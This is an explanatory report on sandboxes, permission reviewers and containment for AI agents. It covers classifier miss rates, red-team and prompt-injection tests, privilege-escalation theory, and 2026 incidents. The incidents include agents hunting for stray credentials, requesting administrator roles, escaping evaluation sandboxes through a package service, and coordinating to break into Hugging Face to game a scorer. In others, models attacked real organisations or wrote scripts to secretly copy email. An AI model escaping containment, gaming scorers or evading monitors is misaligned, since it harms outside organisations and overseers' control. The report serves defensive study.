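When either reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. A false alarm therefore usually adds one more attempt and does not end the session. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases.

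Both systems also limit how many times an agent can be blocked. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Codex ends the agent's current turn, its work on one user message, after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. At the 8.5% false-alarm rate of auto mode's first stage, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed actions. At the full pipeline's rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000.

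The limits matter because, if attempts were independent, a 17% miss rate would let through at least one of three attempts 43% of the time and at least one of ten 84% of the time. Repeats of the same action are not really independent, since the classifier would probably return the same result, but an agent that tries a different route each time comes closer to these figures.

At first, Claude Code ended an unattended session when it reached a limit, because it had no one to prompt. According to Anthropic's later documentation, it still refuses the blocked action but lets the agent continue. This prevents a few false alarms from ending an overnight job, but it also gives an overeager or hijacked agent more attempts when nobody is there to notice.

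Users can overrule both reviewers to some extent. In Codex, a user can approve one denied action for one retry, but Auto-review checks the request again and can still refuse it if its policy does not let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions so that the user can approve them. If Anthropic's server performs the review but returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

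### Tests by outside researchers

Auto mode did much worse when researchers deliberately made the user's wishes unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests with a clear goal but an uncertain target, scope or level of risk. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. Of these actions, 93 were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Among the 160 it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

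The exemption for project edits was most harmful in tasks that involved clearing leftover resources. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents instead edited the files that recorded the system's state, and 92.9% of dangerous actions in these tasks got through. Ji and colleagues say their results do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their requests were much more ambiguous than ordinary traffic. The results do show that the classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how clearly the user has described the job.

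In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much unnecessary access each of five defences would allow. They took tasks from AgentDojo and tested each defence on tool calls that the task did not need, whether or not an agent would have proposed them. They weighted each call by its potential harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affected money or other people. Auto mode allowed 30% of this weighted total. Progent, CaMeL and two other defences allowed 8–13%.

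In return, auto mode refused only 1–3% of the calls that the tasks were entitled to make, while the other defences refused 5–40% of them. But it reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.4 percentage points, while Progent, with the same model making its decisions, did not reduce it. Auto mode scored high for unnecessary access partly because Anthropic built it to block dangerous actions, and many unneeded calls are harmless. But it also allowed 74 of 581 attacks that the benchmark supplied, while the others allowed between 16 and 46 of 609.

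Sharma and colleagues made the agent propose each call by writing the call into its standing instructions. When they put the same text in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. This is consistent with its rules, which treat the user's words as authorisation, but it means auto mode offers little protection when an attacker persuades a user to paste in a harmful request, as happened to an employee in Anthropic's internal exercise in February 2026.

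Anthropic also arranged for Apollo Research to test the classifier. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested it again. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a second set it had not. On the second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The gains on this set suggest that the changes work beyond the examples Apollo shared. Anthropic published these figures without sample sizes, and Apollo's account contains no figures.

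### Prompt injection and the 720 attempts

In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that no prompt injection had succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. It commissioned the test from another company, Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios and ran each 10 times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

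| Agent | Reviewer | Successful attacks |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each |
| The latest Claude models, on average | None | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode. If the average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the test gives little evidence of how well it would protect a model that was easier to fool. The Codex results are better evidence of the value of a boundary. Successful attacks fell by about two-thirds, from 137 to 42, when the sandbox and Auto-review replaced full access.

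Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison, so the attacks were not tailored to any of the tested models. A real attacker could adapt to the current model and to auto mode, as the attacks in AutoDojo adapted to other defences. The result is also less precise than 720 attempts would suggest, because they cover only 72 distinct scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with about 4% of possible attacks working.

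The comparison with Codex has other limits. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection, so the test left out protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their browser extensions. The test used the versions available on 17 July 2026, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review that could change the results. Willison responded that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on 26 August 2026 the security researcher Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 that got past auto mode in three of five runs.

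Neither developer presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, partly because auto mode had blocked more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately conceals its aims. Such a model could write an innocent-looking escalation request, or cause harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

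### Judging a command by its effects

A reviewer could avoid the Makefile problem if it knew what a command would do before deciding. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in a container and lets the reviewer examine the effects. Caper saves a copy of the container's state, then runs the command with the network off and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and where it tries to connect. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the new state and shows the agent the output. If the model refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

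Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on 682 coding tasks. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks under Caper and in 14.8–21.2% under the others. They also wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a safe version, identical except that the tool was harmless. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous versions, and the other six systems did so in at least 35.3%. Caper wrongly blocked the necessary command in 1.0% of the safe versions. Reviewers that read only the text tended to block both versions or neither.

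The second set of tasks suits Caper particularly well because its designers wrote the tasks to hide harm from anyone who reads only the command. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode, one of the six systems, with an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's, so its results may differ from the real product's. Each system attempted each task only once.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its container. The network is off, so if a command tries to upload a file, the upload fails and Caper can report the attempt. But if the user wants the agent to update a live website or send a payment, a trial run without a network will not show what the action would do. A trial run with a network would carry out the action before the reviewer could refuse it.

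## How can an agent be kept from widening its own permissions?

Sandbox profiles, tool policies and reviewers' instructions all have to be stored somewhere, often as files on the computer where the agent works. An agent that can edit those files can change its own limits. A boundary therefore needs a further property: nothing the agent does may loosen the policy that governs it. Let *A*(*P*) again be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. If *P*₀ is the policy at the start of a task and *P*ₙ is the policy after the agent has taken *n* actions, the property requires

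*A*(*P*ₙ) ⊆ *A*(*P*₀)

for every sequence of actions the agent could take, unless someone entitled to widen the policy did so along the way. Access that an agent obtains by its own act, without such a decision, is a self-granted permission. It doesn't require bad intent, since an overeager agent may treat a refusal as one more fault to fix.

Even if its settings file is protected, an agent can widen its permissions by writing a script that a less restricted program later runs, using a password it finds, or requesting a broader role than its task needs. It can also hand work to a sub-agent with more access, or persuade whoever approves its requests.

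### Settings and files that other programs run

A coding agent has to write to its project folder, which often contains the agent's own settings. Codex therefore keeps parts of a writable workspace read-only. OpenAI lists three protected directories: `.codex` and `.agents`, which hold files that configure agents, and `.git`, where git keeps a project's history and settings. Codex protects everything inside them and, if `.git` is only a pointer to another directory, that directory too. Git can run scripts stored in its directory, so if an agent could write one, the script might run outside the sandbox the next time the developer used git from an ordinary terminal.

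OpenAI says `.codex` and `.agents` are protected when those directories exist, so it is unclear whether a command could create a missing one. The read-only rule also applies only within the sandbox, so it doesn't restrict a command that a person or Auto-review has allowed to run outside the sandbox.

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team, sets a stricter standard, under which agents have no way to change their configuration files, wherever those files are. The user may edit them by hand but may not approve an edit by the agent. One reason is that hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at certain events, often run outside the sandbox, as do the commands that start local MCP servers. A malicious hook saved in a shared project can also affect every colleague who downloads the project.

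Auto mode relies partly on the judgement of Anthropic's classifier, which by default should block changes to the agent's own permission settings and anything that would give someone lasting access, such as a new login key or a scheduled job. The classifier sometimes misses dangerous actions, whereas an operating system that correctly enforces a read-only directory refuses every write to it.

Some files influence an agent without changing its permissions. Anthropic warns that planted instructions can survive in an agent's memory, in CLAUDE.md or in the saved state of a scheduled agent, and load again each time the agent starts. An agent that edited CLAUDE.md would also gain some influence over auto mode's classifier, which reads the file. Codex has a similar weakness because users can write Auto-review's policy in their local settings.

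### Settings from administrators and strangers

An organisation can set rules that neither the agent nor its user can change. In Codex, an administrator's requirements override the user's reviewer policy and can restrict which reviewers the user may choose. Claude Code's managed settings let an administrator choose the default permission mode or turn auto mode off. The organisation has to keep these rules where the user's account cannot write, because the agent usually runs under that account and could otherwise change them. NVIDIA recommends using such rules to block access to sensitive files and network destinations even when a user approves it.

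Settings can also come from strangers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of weaknesses that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review a proposed change, and the project's settings file defines a hook. Claude Code read project settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the hook ran before the user could answer. Reviewing tool calls could not have prevented this, because the harness ran the hook without any request from the model.

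Anthropic fixed all three weaknesses by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept the folder before it reads or runs the project's configuration. Codex may also start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder. But the user has only judged the folder as it was when they accepted it, and a later update can bring new settings. Anthropic describes the same problem with hosted tools, whose behaviour can change at any time after the user approves them.

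A user's old rules can cause trouble too. Auto mode ignores broad allow rules but leaves them in the user's settings, and according to Anthropic, they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If a user leaves auto mode to carry out one action that auto mode will never approve, all the suspended rules apply until the user switches back.

### Found credentials and oversized roles

An agent can exceed its permissions without changing any setting if it finds someone else's password. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens instead of asking for help. Auto mode should block such a search, because a token found this way might have been issued for a different job.

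A harness can also make credentials that an agent finds useless. In Cowork, a proxy checks requests to Anthropic's own service and rejects any that don't use the token issued to that session. Any other key fails, whether the agent found it in a folder or an attacker put it there. Anthropic placed this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers'. Proxies usually sit outside the sandbox, and an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable this one. The check also covers only Anthropic's service, so a stolen key for another permitted site could still work.

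An agent may openly request more access than its task needs. In one case at Anthropic, a user told Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. It doesn't say who would have received the role. If Claude could have used the role, it would have controlled everything in the account, including the rules that limited its own access.

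Auto mode's comparison can be written as *R* \ *N*, where *R* is the set of operations the role allows and *N* is the set the task needs. The result is the excess, the operations that the role allows but the task doesn't need. For a billing reader, *N* contains a few read operations, while the administrator's *R* contains every operation in the account. A small excess may be unavoidable because cloud companies offer roles as fixed bundles, but here almost the whole role was excess.

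A prefix rule would probably miss this, since the commands for assigning a harmless role and a dangerous one can differ only in the role's name. A bounded tool could accept only a short list of roles, or the company could give the agent an account that cannot assign any role broader than its own. Both would work even if a reviewer misjudged the request, but someone would have to anticipate which roles the agent might legitimately need to assign.

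### Whether a right can spread

Each of these defences closes one route to wider permissions. It would be better to have a program that checked the whole system at once, but *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no program can determine, for every possible system, whether an agent could ever obtain a particular right.

An access matrix is a table that describes a system's permissions. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as "read" or "own". Subjects can also be objects, so they have columns too. The system has a fixed set of commands that change the table. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. One command might let a file's owner give another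 subject the right to read it.

A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not already contain it. The starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak. Sharing a file is a leak, so leaks are not necessarily bad. An owner can always give access away, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before testing it. For an agent, this would mean removing the user and the administrators, then asking whether the agent and the programs it can influence could obtain the right among themselves. The answer would rest on the assumption that nobody persuades the user or an administrator to grant the right.

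The proof turns a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a protection system. A Turing machine moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and changing symbols. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell by a subject. The subject's right over itself stands for the symbol in the cell, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. For every move the machine can make, the system has a command that changes the rights to match. The system creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape.

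In this system, one particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. A program that could always determine whether a right will leak could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which mathematicians had already proved impossible.

Real computers have limited storage, so the proof does not apply to them exactly. A system that cannot create new subjects or objects has only finitely many possible tables, and a program could in principle check them all. But Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is still as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory. The known methods could take impractically long for large systems.

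The question is easier if each command makes only one change to the table. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found that the original analysis of this case had wrongly ignored commands that delete rights. They repaired the proof, and an algorithm can still answer the question. But few real systems are this simple, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

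Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to the general result. It represents permissions as arrows from subjects to the things they can use, and allows only four kinds of change. A subject can take rights from anything it holds the "take" right over, pass its own rights to anything it holds the "grant" right over, create new objects, and give up rights. Under these rules, a program can decide whether a right could spread, even if subjects can create any number of objects, and the time it needs is proportional to the size of the diagram.

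The theorem therefore rules out a general checker that can decide whether any given design is safe, but a developer may still be able to prove that a particular boundary is safe. This is difficult for an agent with a shell and several cloud accounts, because its access depends on many services, each with its own sharing rules. The developer has a better chance with a few rules chosen to make safety easy to prove.

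### Passing on only what one holds

Tripunitara and Li give a small example of such a rule. Alice owns a file, and the only command that gives anyone the right to read it requires the giver to have that right already. Nobody has the right at the start, so nobody can ever obtain it. The proof takes one sentence, however many other commands the system has.

The same reasoning applies when agents start sub-agents. For example, a harness might let each agent pass on only permissions it holds, so a main agent that may only read a project, edit it and run its tests could give a sub-agent only those permissions.

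| Step | What happens | Permissions held by all agents together |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Start | The main agent begins work | Read, edit, test |
| 1 | The main agent starts a tester with permission to read and test | Read, edit, test |
| 2 | The tester starts a log reader with permission to read | Read, edit, test |
| 3 | Planted text misleads the log reader, which tries to start a sub-agent with permission to publish | Read, edit, test |

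The harness refuses the third step because the log reader cannot publish. In general, let *U* be all the permissions that the agents hold together, *H* the permissions of the agent that starts a new one, and *G* those it passes on. The rule requires *G* ⊆ *H*, and *H* is already part of *U*, so

*U* ∪ *G* = *U*.

The total set of permissions does not grow at this step or, by the same argument, at any later one. If the harness had instead given each new sub-agent a standard set of tools that included publishing, the log reader could have obtained a permission that the main agent was never given.

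The rule fails if an agent can start something the rule doesn't cover. For example, the Codex user had permanently allowed an unrestricted second copy, so an agent working for that user could get full access in one step. A password in a readable file similarly gives an agent permissions that the harness's limits don't account for.

When the harness withdraws a temporary permission, such as the main agent's permission to edit, a sub-agent may still hold a copy and could pass it back. The calculation above does not detect this, because the total stays within the original set. Harrison and colleagues' definition counts it as a leak, because the right enters a cell that lacked it a moment earlier. Tripunitara and Li argue that it makes more sense to ask whether a right appears where it was absent at the start, but the older definition may be more useful for agents with temporary permissions.

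### Influence without permission

An agent may not need a permission if it can get another agent to do what it is not permitted to do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* gives the example of an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. A review that lists each agent's permissions separately may miss this. The paper proposes a map of influence between agents. The map has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided their combined reach is large enough to matter. Messages count in both directions because a sub-agent's reply can carry planted instructions back to the agent that gave it the work. An agent's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. The map measures possible exposure and does not show that any agent would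 obey another.

Auto mode checks the instructions sent to a sub-agent more strictly than the results it returns. According to Anthropic, the classifier can block instructions before the sub-agent receives them, but if the finished work looks wrong, the harness still delivers the results, with a warning. The main agent then has to decide how far to trust them. In its post on containment, Anthropic warns developers not to trust a sub-agent's report more than ordinary tool results just because it comes from their own system.

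*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that enforces rules about influence. In one of the paper's attacks, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside supplier. The agent has hidden instructions to ask the household's smart-lock agent to open the front door before each search. The search agent isn't permitted to unlock anything, but the lock agent is, and it obeys, which makes it a confused deputy. The lock agent never passes on its permission, so a rule about passing on permissions would not stop the attack.

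SEAgent uses mandatory access control, which applies central rules regardless of what individual agents decide. Developers label each agent as trusted or unverified, and each tool by what it does, how sensitive it is and whether its output may contain text from strangers. As the agents work, SEAgent records in a graph which agent, tool or database passed information to which. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool rated above low sensitivity, however many other agents lie between them. This rule stops the unlocking because the request began with the unverified search agent.

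Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent with four rules on two sets of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. No attack from either set succeeded against SEAgent. Without a defence, 39.14% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, as did up to 80% of the InjecAgent attacks that planted instructions in a database the agent consults.

The zero rates depend on correct labels and on rules that fit the tests. In InjecAgent's data-stealing attacks, for example, the agent sends private data out by email, which one of the four rules forbids. A model proposed the labels and people corrected them. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the defence against confused deputies only with the smart-lock case, because they found no large benchmark for such attacks.

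To measure how much SEAgent disrupted ordinary work, Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and two (5.13%) of those that needed more. Compared with the undefended agent, its accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower on two-tool tasks and about 4 points higher on the others. In both blocked tasks, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove these false alarms, but almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. They also ran tests with up to nine cooperating agents but did not enforce SEAgent's rules, so the results don't show how often it would block legitimate cooperation.

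The rules are imprecise because they follow paths and mostly ignore what was passed along them. Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door and says that her ID is in a recent message. An attacker could add a different ID to that message. If SEAgent labels messages from guests as unverified outside text, it blocks access for both the attacker and the daughter.

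SEAgent also allows any call that no rule forbids, although Saltzer and Schroeder advise denying access by default. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their permissions only when an attacker prompts them to, an assumption that doesn't cover Claude's choice of an administrator role in the billing case. If no untrusted source influenced that choice, SEAgent's four rules would have had no path to block.

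### Designs with and without exceptions

SEAgent's rules can also require it to ask the user, who may answer "Always allow this pattern". SEAgent then adds a rule for that path, which takes priority from then on. The user grants this permission, not the agent, but one careless approval gives an agent or attacker lasting access. NVIDIA considers such standing approvals inadequate and wants a new decision each time an action would break the isolation rules, but this is safer only if people still read the requests.

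If a component can lift an agent's limits, the agent can try to persuade it to do so. In Claude Code, an outside process can exempt a command from the sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no such component, so nothing the agent wrote could get it an exception.

Codex users can choose either arrangement. They can keep the sandbox and set Codex never to ask for approval, so it does what it can within those limits. OpenAI also offers a setting between the two, in which the user answers some kinds of request and Codex automatically refuses others. For example, a user could review requests from outside tools but have Codex reject every request for additional permissions.

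The strict arrangement can't adapt to unexpected needs. Suppose an agent working overnight needs a software package from a host that isn't on the allowlist. If somebody can grant an exception, the agent can ask for access to that one host and continue. Otherwise it has to manage without the package or stop until the developer changes the settings and restarts it in the morning. A developer who loses several nights this way may give the next agent unrestricted network access, which is worse than a single approved exception.

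Someone can change even a strict boundary. In Cowork, users choose which folders to share and whether the agent can only read them, can also write, or can write but not delete. An administrator can limit which folders users may choose. Users and administrators make these decisions before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote, so planted text can't influence them. But users have to decide without knowing what the task will need.

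## Where have these boundaries failed, and why?

People who set a boundary in advance rely on assumptions about what it will allow. In the best-documented failures of 2026, the people responsible believed their limits were working, but they were wrong about an allowed destination, a service inside the boundary, or whether the limit was on. A fix for one bug may not last long if the false assumption remains, as OpenAI found in July.

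### An allowed destination that did more than expected

Claude Cowork's virtual machine can connect only to domains on an allowlist, which Anthropic intended to keep a user's files away from strangers. The list had to include Anthropic's own service, because Cowork cannot work without it.

An outside party then disclosed a way for files to leave through that service. According to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions, which Claude followed, sending other files from the folder to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. The proxy let the traffic through because the destination was on its list. Anthropic had assumed that a trusted destination meant a trusted recipient, but its service stores files for all its customers, who can include attackers. Keeping the user's credentials outside the virtual machine did not help because the attacker had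 supplied their own key.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is really a grant of capabilities. Let *F*(*d*) be the set of operations that domain *d* will perform for anyone who can send it a request. A list of domains then grants

*G* = ⋃ *F*(*d*), taken over every domain *d* on the list.

Cowork needed Anthropic's service to run the model, but the service also stored files for any account, which Cowork did not need. A proxy that checks only the domain name cannot allow one operation and block the other. Even a short list of allowed domains can therefore permit a lot, since a single large storage or code-hosting site may accept uploads to millions of accounts. What the list permits can also grow after approval, because a site's owner can add features at any time.

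Anthropic's fix, the proxy that accepts only the session's own token, restricted what Cowork could do at this one destination. The proxy also refuses requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere. Other domains on an allowlist would need their own checks, which a proxy can perform only if it can read the traffic. Logs are a poor substitute because, as Anthropic notes, when planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

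OpenAI had a similar problem in May 2026. Some of its training workloads could get web content through a centrally controlled cache. OpenAI's technical report says that agents also used this route to create things on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, using login tokens that other people had left publicly exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the much larger break-in two months later.

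### A permitted service with a way out of its own

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran each agent in a separate container with no direct internet access. The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them download packages from an internal service running Artifactory, which could fetch packages from the internet.

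OpenAI had assumed that the package service, Artifactory, would only give the agents packages. However, flaws in Artifactory made it a "confused deputy", letting agents with no network access of their own use its access to contact other sites. The agents also shared the service, so they could leave messages there for one another. At first they needed no flaw to do this, since OpenAI had given them a common login.

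| Date in 2026 | Event |
| :- | :- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service, and an internal team notices around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service; an alert follows, but responders advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings the service down, and OpenAI takes it offline |
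| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume, and agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

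Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because a small part of the activity was missing from the data and the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They concentrated on 7–13 July and did not check OpenAI's account of earlier events or its planned repairs.

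Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that searched for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Both accounts describe agents pursuing a good score by unauthorised means. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but they thought the scorer might also check how they had obtained them, which it did not.

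OpenAI repaired the boundary twice. After the outage in early July, it removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests that agents could make. This closed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents could still reach a service with internet access, and they found another flaw within about a day of the restart. After 20 July, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment, required every workload to run in a small virtual machine and at first blocked all outgoing connections.

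The longer-term design bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. Two separate sets of controls enforce this, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster. OpenAI is also adding protections to stop workloads from changing their own network limits. High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service if a particular job requires it, and OpenAI now depends on that service much as it depended on Artifactory.

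Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI also failed to act on warnings, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The team that noticed the message board in May had seen part of the problem, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to these evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so this is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack. An earlier alert would also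 have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the evaluation, which they did not do in June.

### Isolation that was missing

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

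Anthropic had intended these evaluations to run without internet access, and it told the models in its prompts that they had none. The environment belonged to an outside partner, Irregular, and neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left its internet connection open. The agents could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the environment.

In one evaluation, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

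Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these.

It also revised its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they reached was part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

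The inaccurate prompt may have contributed by giving the models a reason to dismiss those signs. Anthropic now recommends that evaluators write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model it has no access. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This seems likely, because the models used a connection that was already open. Isolation is not an option when a test needs the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test for which it had deliberately been given internet access.

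Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. A basic version of this check takes little work. A program inside the sandbox tries to reach an outside address, and the evaluation starts only if the attempt fails. Before the real runs, partners should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. During the runs, a monitor should end any exercise that goes beyond its permitted scope.

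The misconfiguration lasted so long because nobody was looking for it. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest incident known in July had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident took about seven months to find. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

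Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new live monitors reliably detected this kind of behaviour, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and the harm was not real. OpenAI's new defences also rely on reading agents' reasoning. Its agents often stated their intentions explicitly, which makes such monitors more useful, but a model that has reasoned its way to a false belief may unintentionally mislead them.

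### Disclosures from the autumn of 2026

In October, Trajectory Labs, the company that had tested auto mode against prompt injection, asked a group of agents to obtain the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The researchers also told them repeatedly never to stop.

About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website, according to *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language article on andreyex.ru based on a BleepingComputer report. Over three hours, Epoch AI recorded 36,411 requests to a test address it had set up to observe them. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed and found their way back to the original. After the researchers blocked direct access, the agents tried other routes.

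Giving an agent a copy does not confine it if it can still reach the original over the network. Blocking one address does not confine it either, because the agent can still reach any address that nobody has blocked. An allowlist would have blocked all of those addresses by default. The account is second-hand, and Epoch AI could not confirm Trajectory Labs' statement that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

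A boundary can also fail when trusted software outside the sandbox acts on something the agent wrote inside it. An OpenAI disclosure in November shows what an agent might write. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The scripts never ran, and no email went out. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection.

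### Do more able models make sandboxes obsolete?

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argues that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. It also reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

In the OpenAI incident, agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, even though OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox beforehand. Some also took control of the virtual machine that surrounded their sandbox. The number of agents made matters worse, because one agent could post a discovery and hundreds of others could use it.

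The other failures required much less ability. In Cowork, Claude followed planted instructions and used an ordinary feature of a permitted service. In Anthropic's evaluations, the connection was already open, and Anthropic says the models used basic techniques once online. Weaker models would have had the same access, though they might have done less damage.

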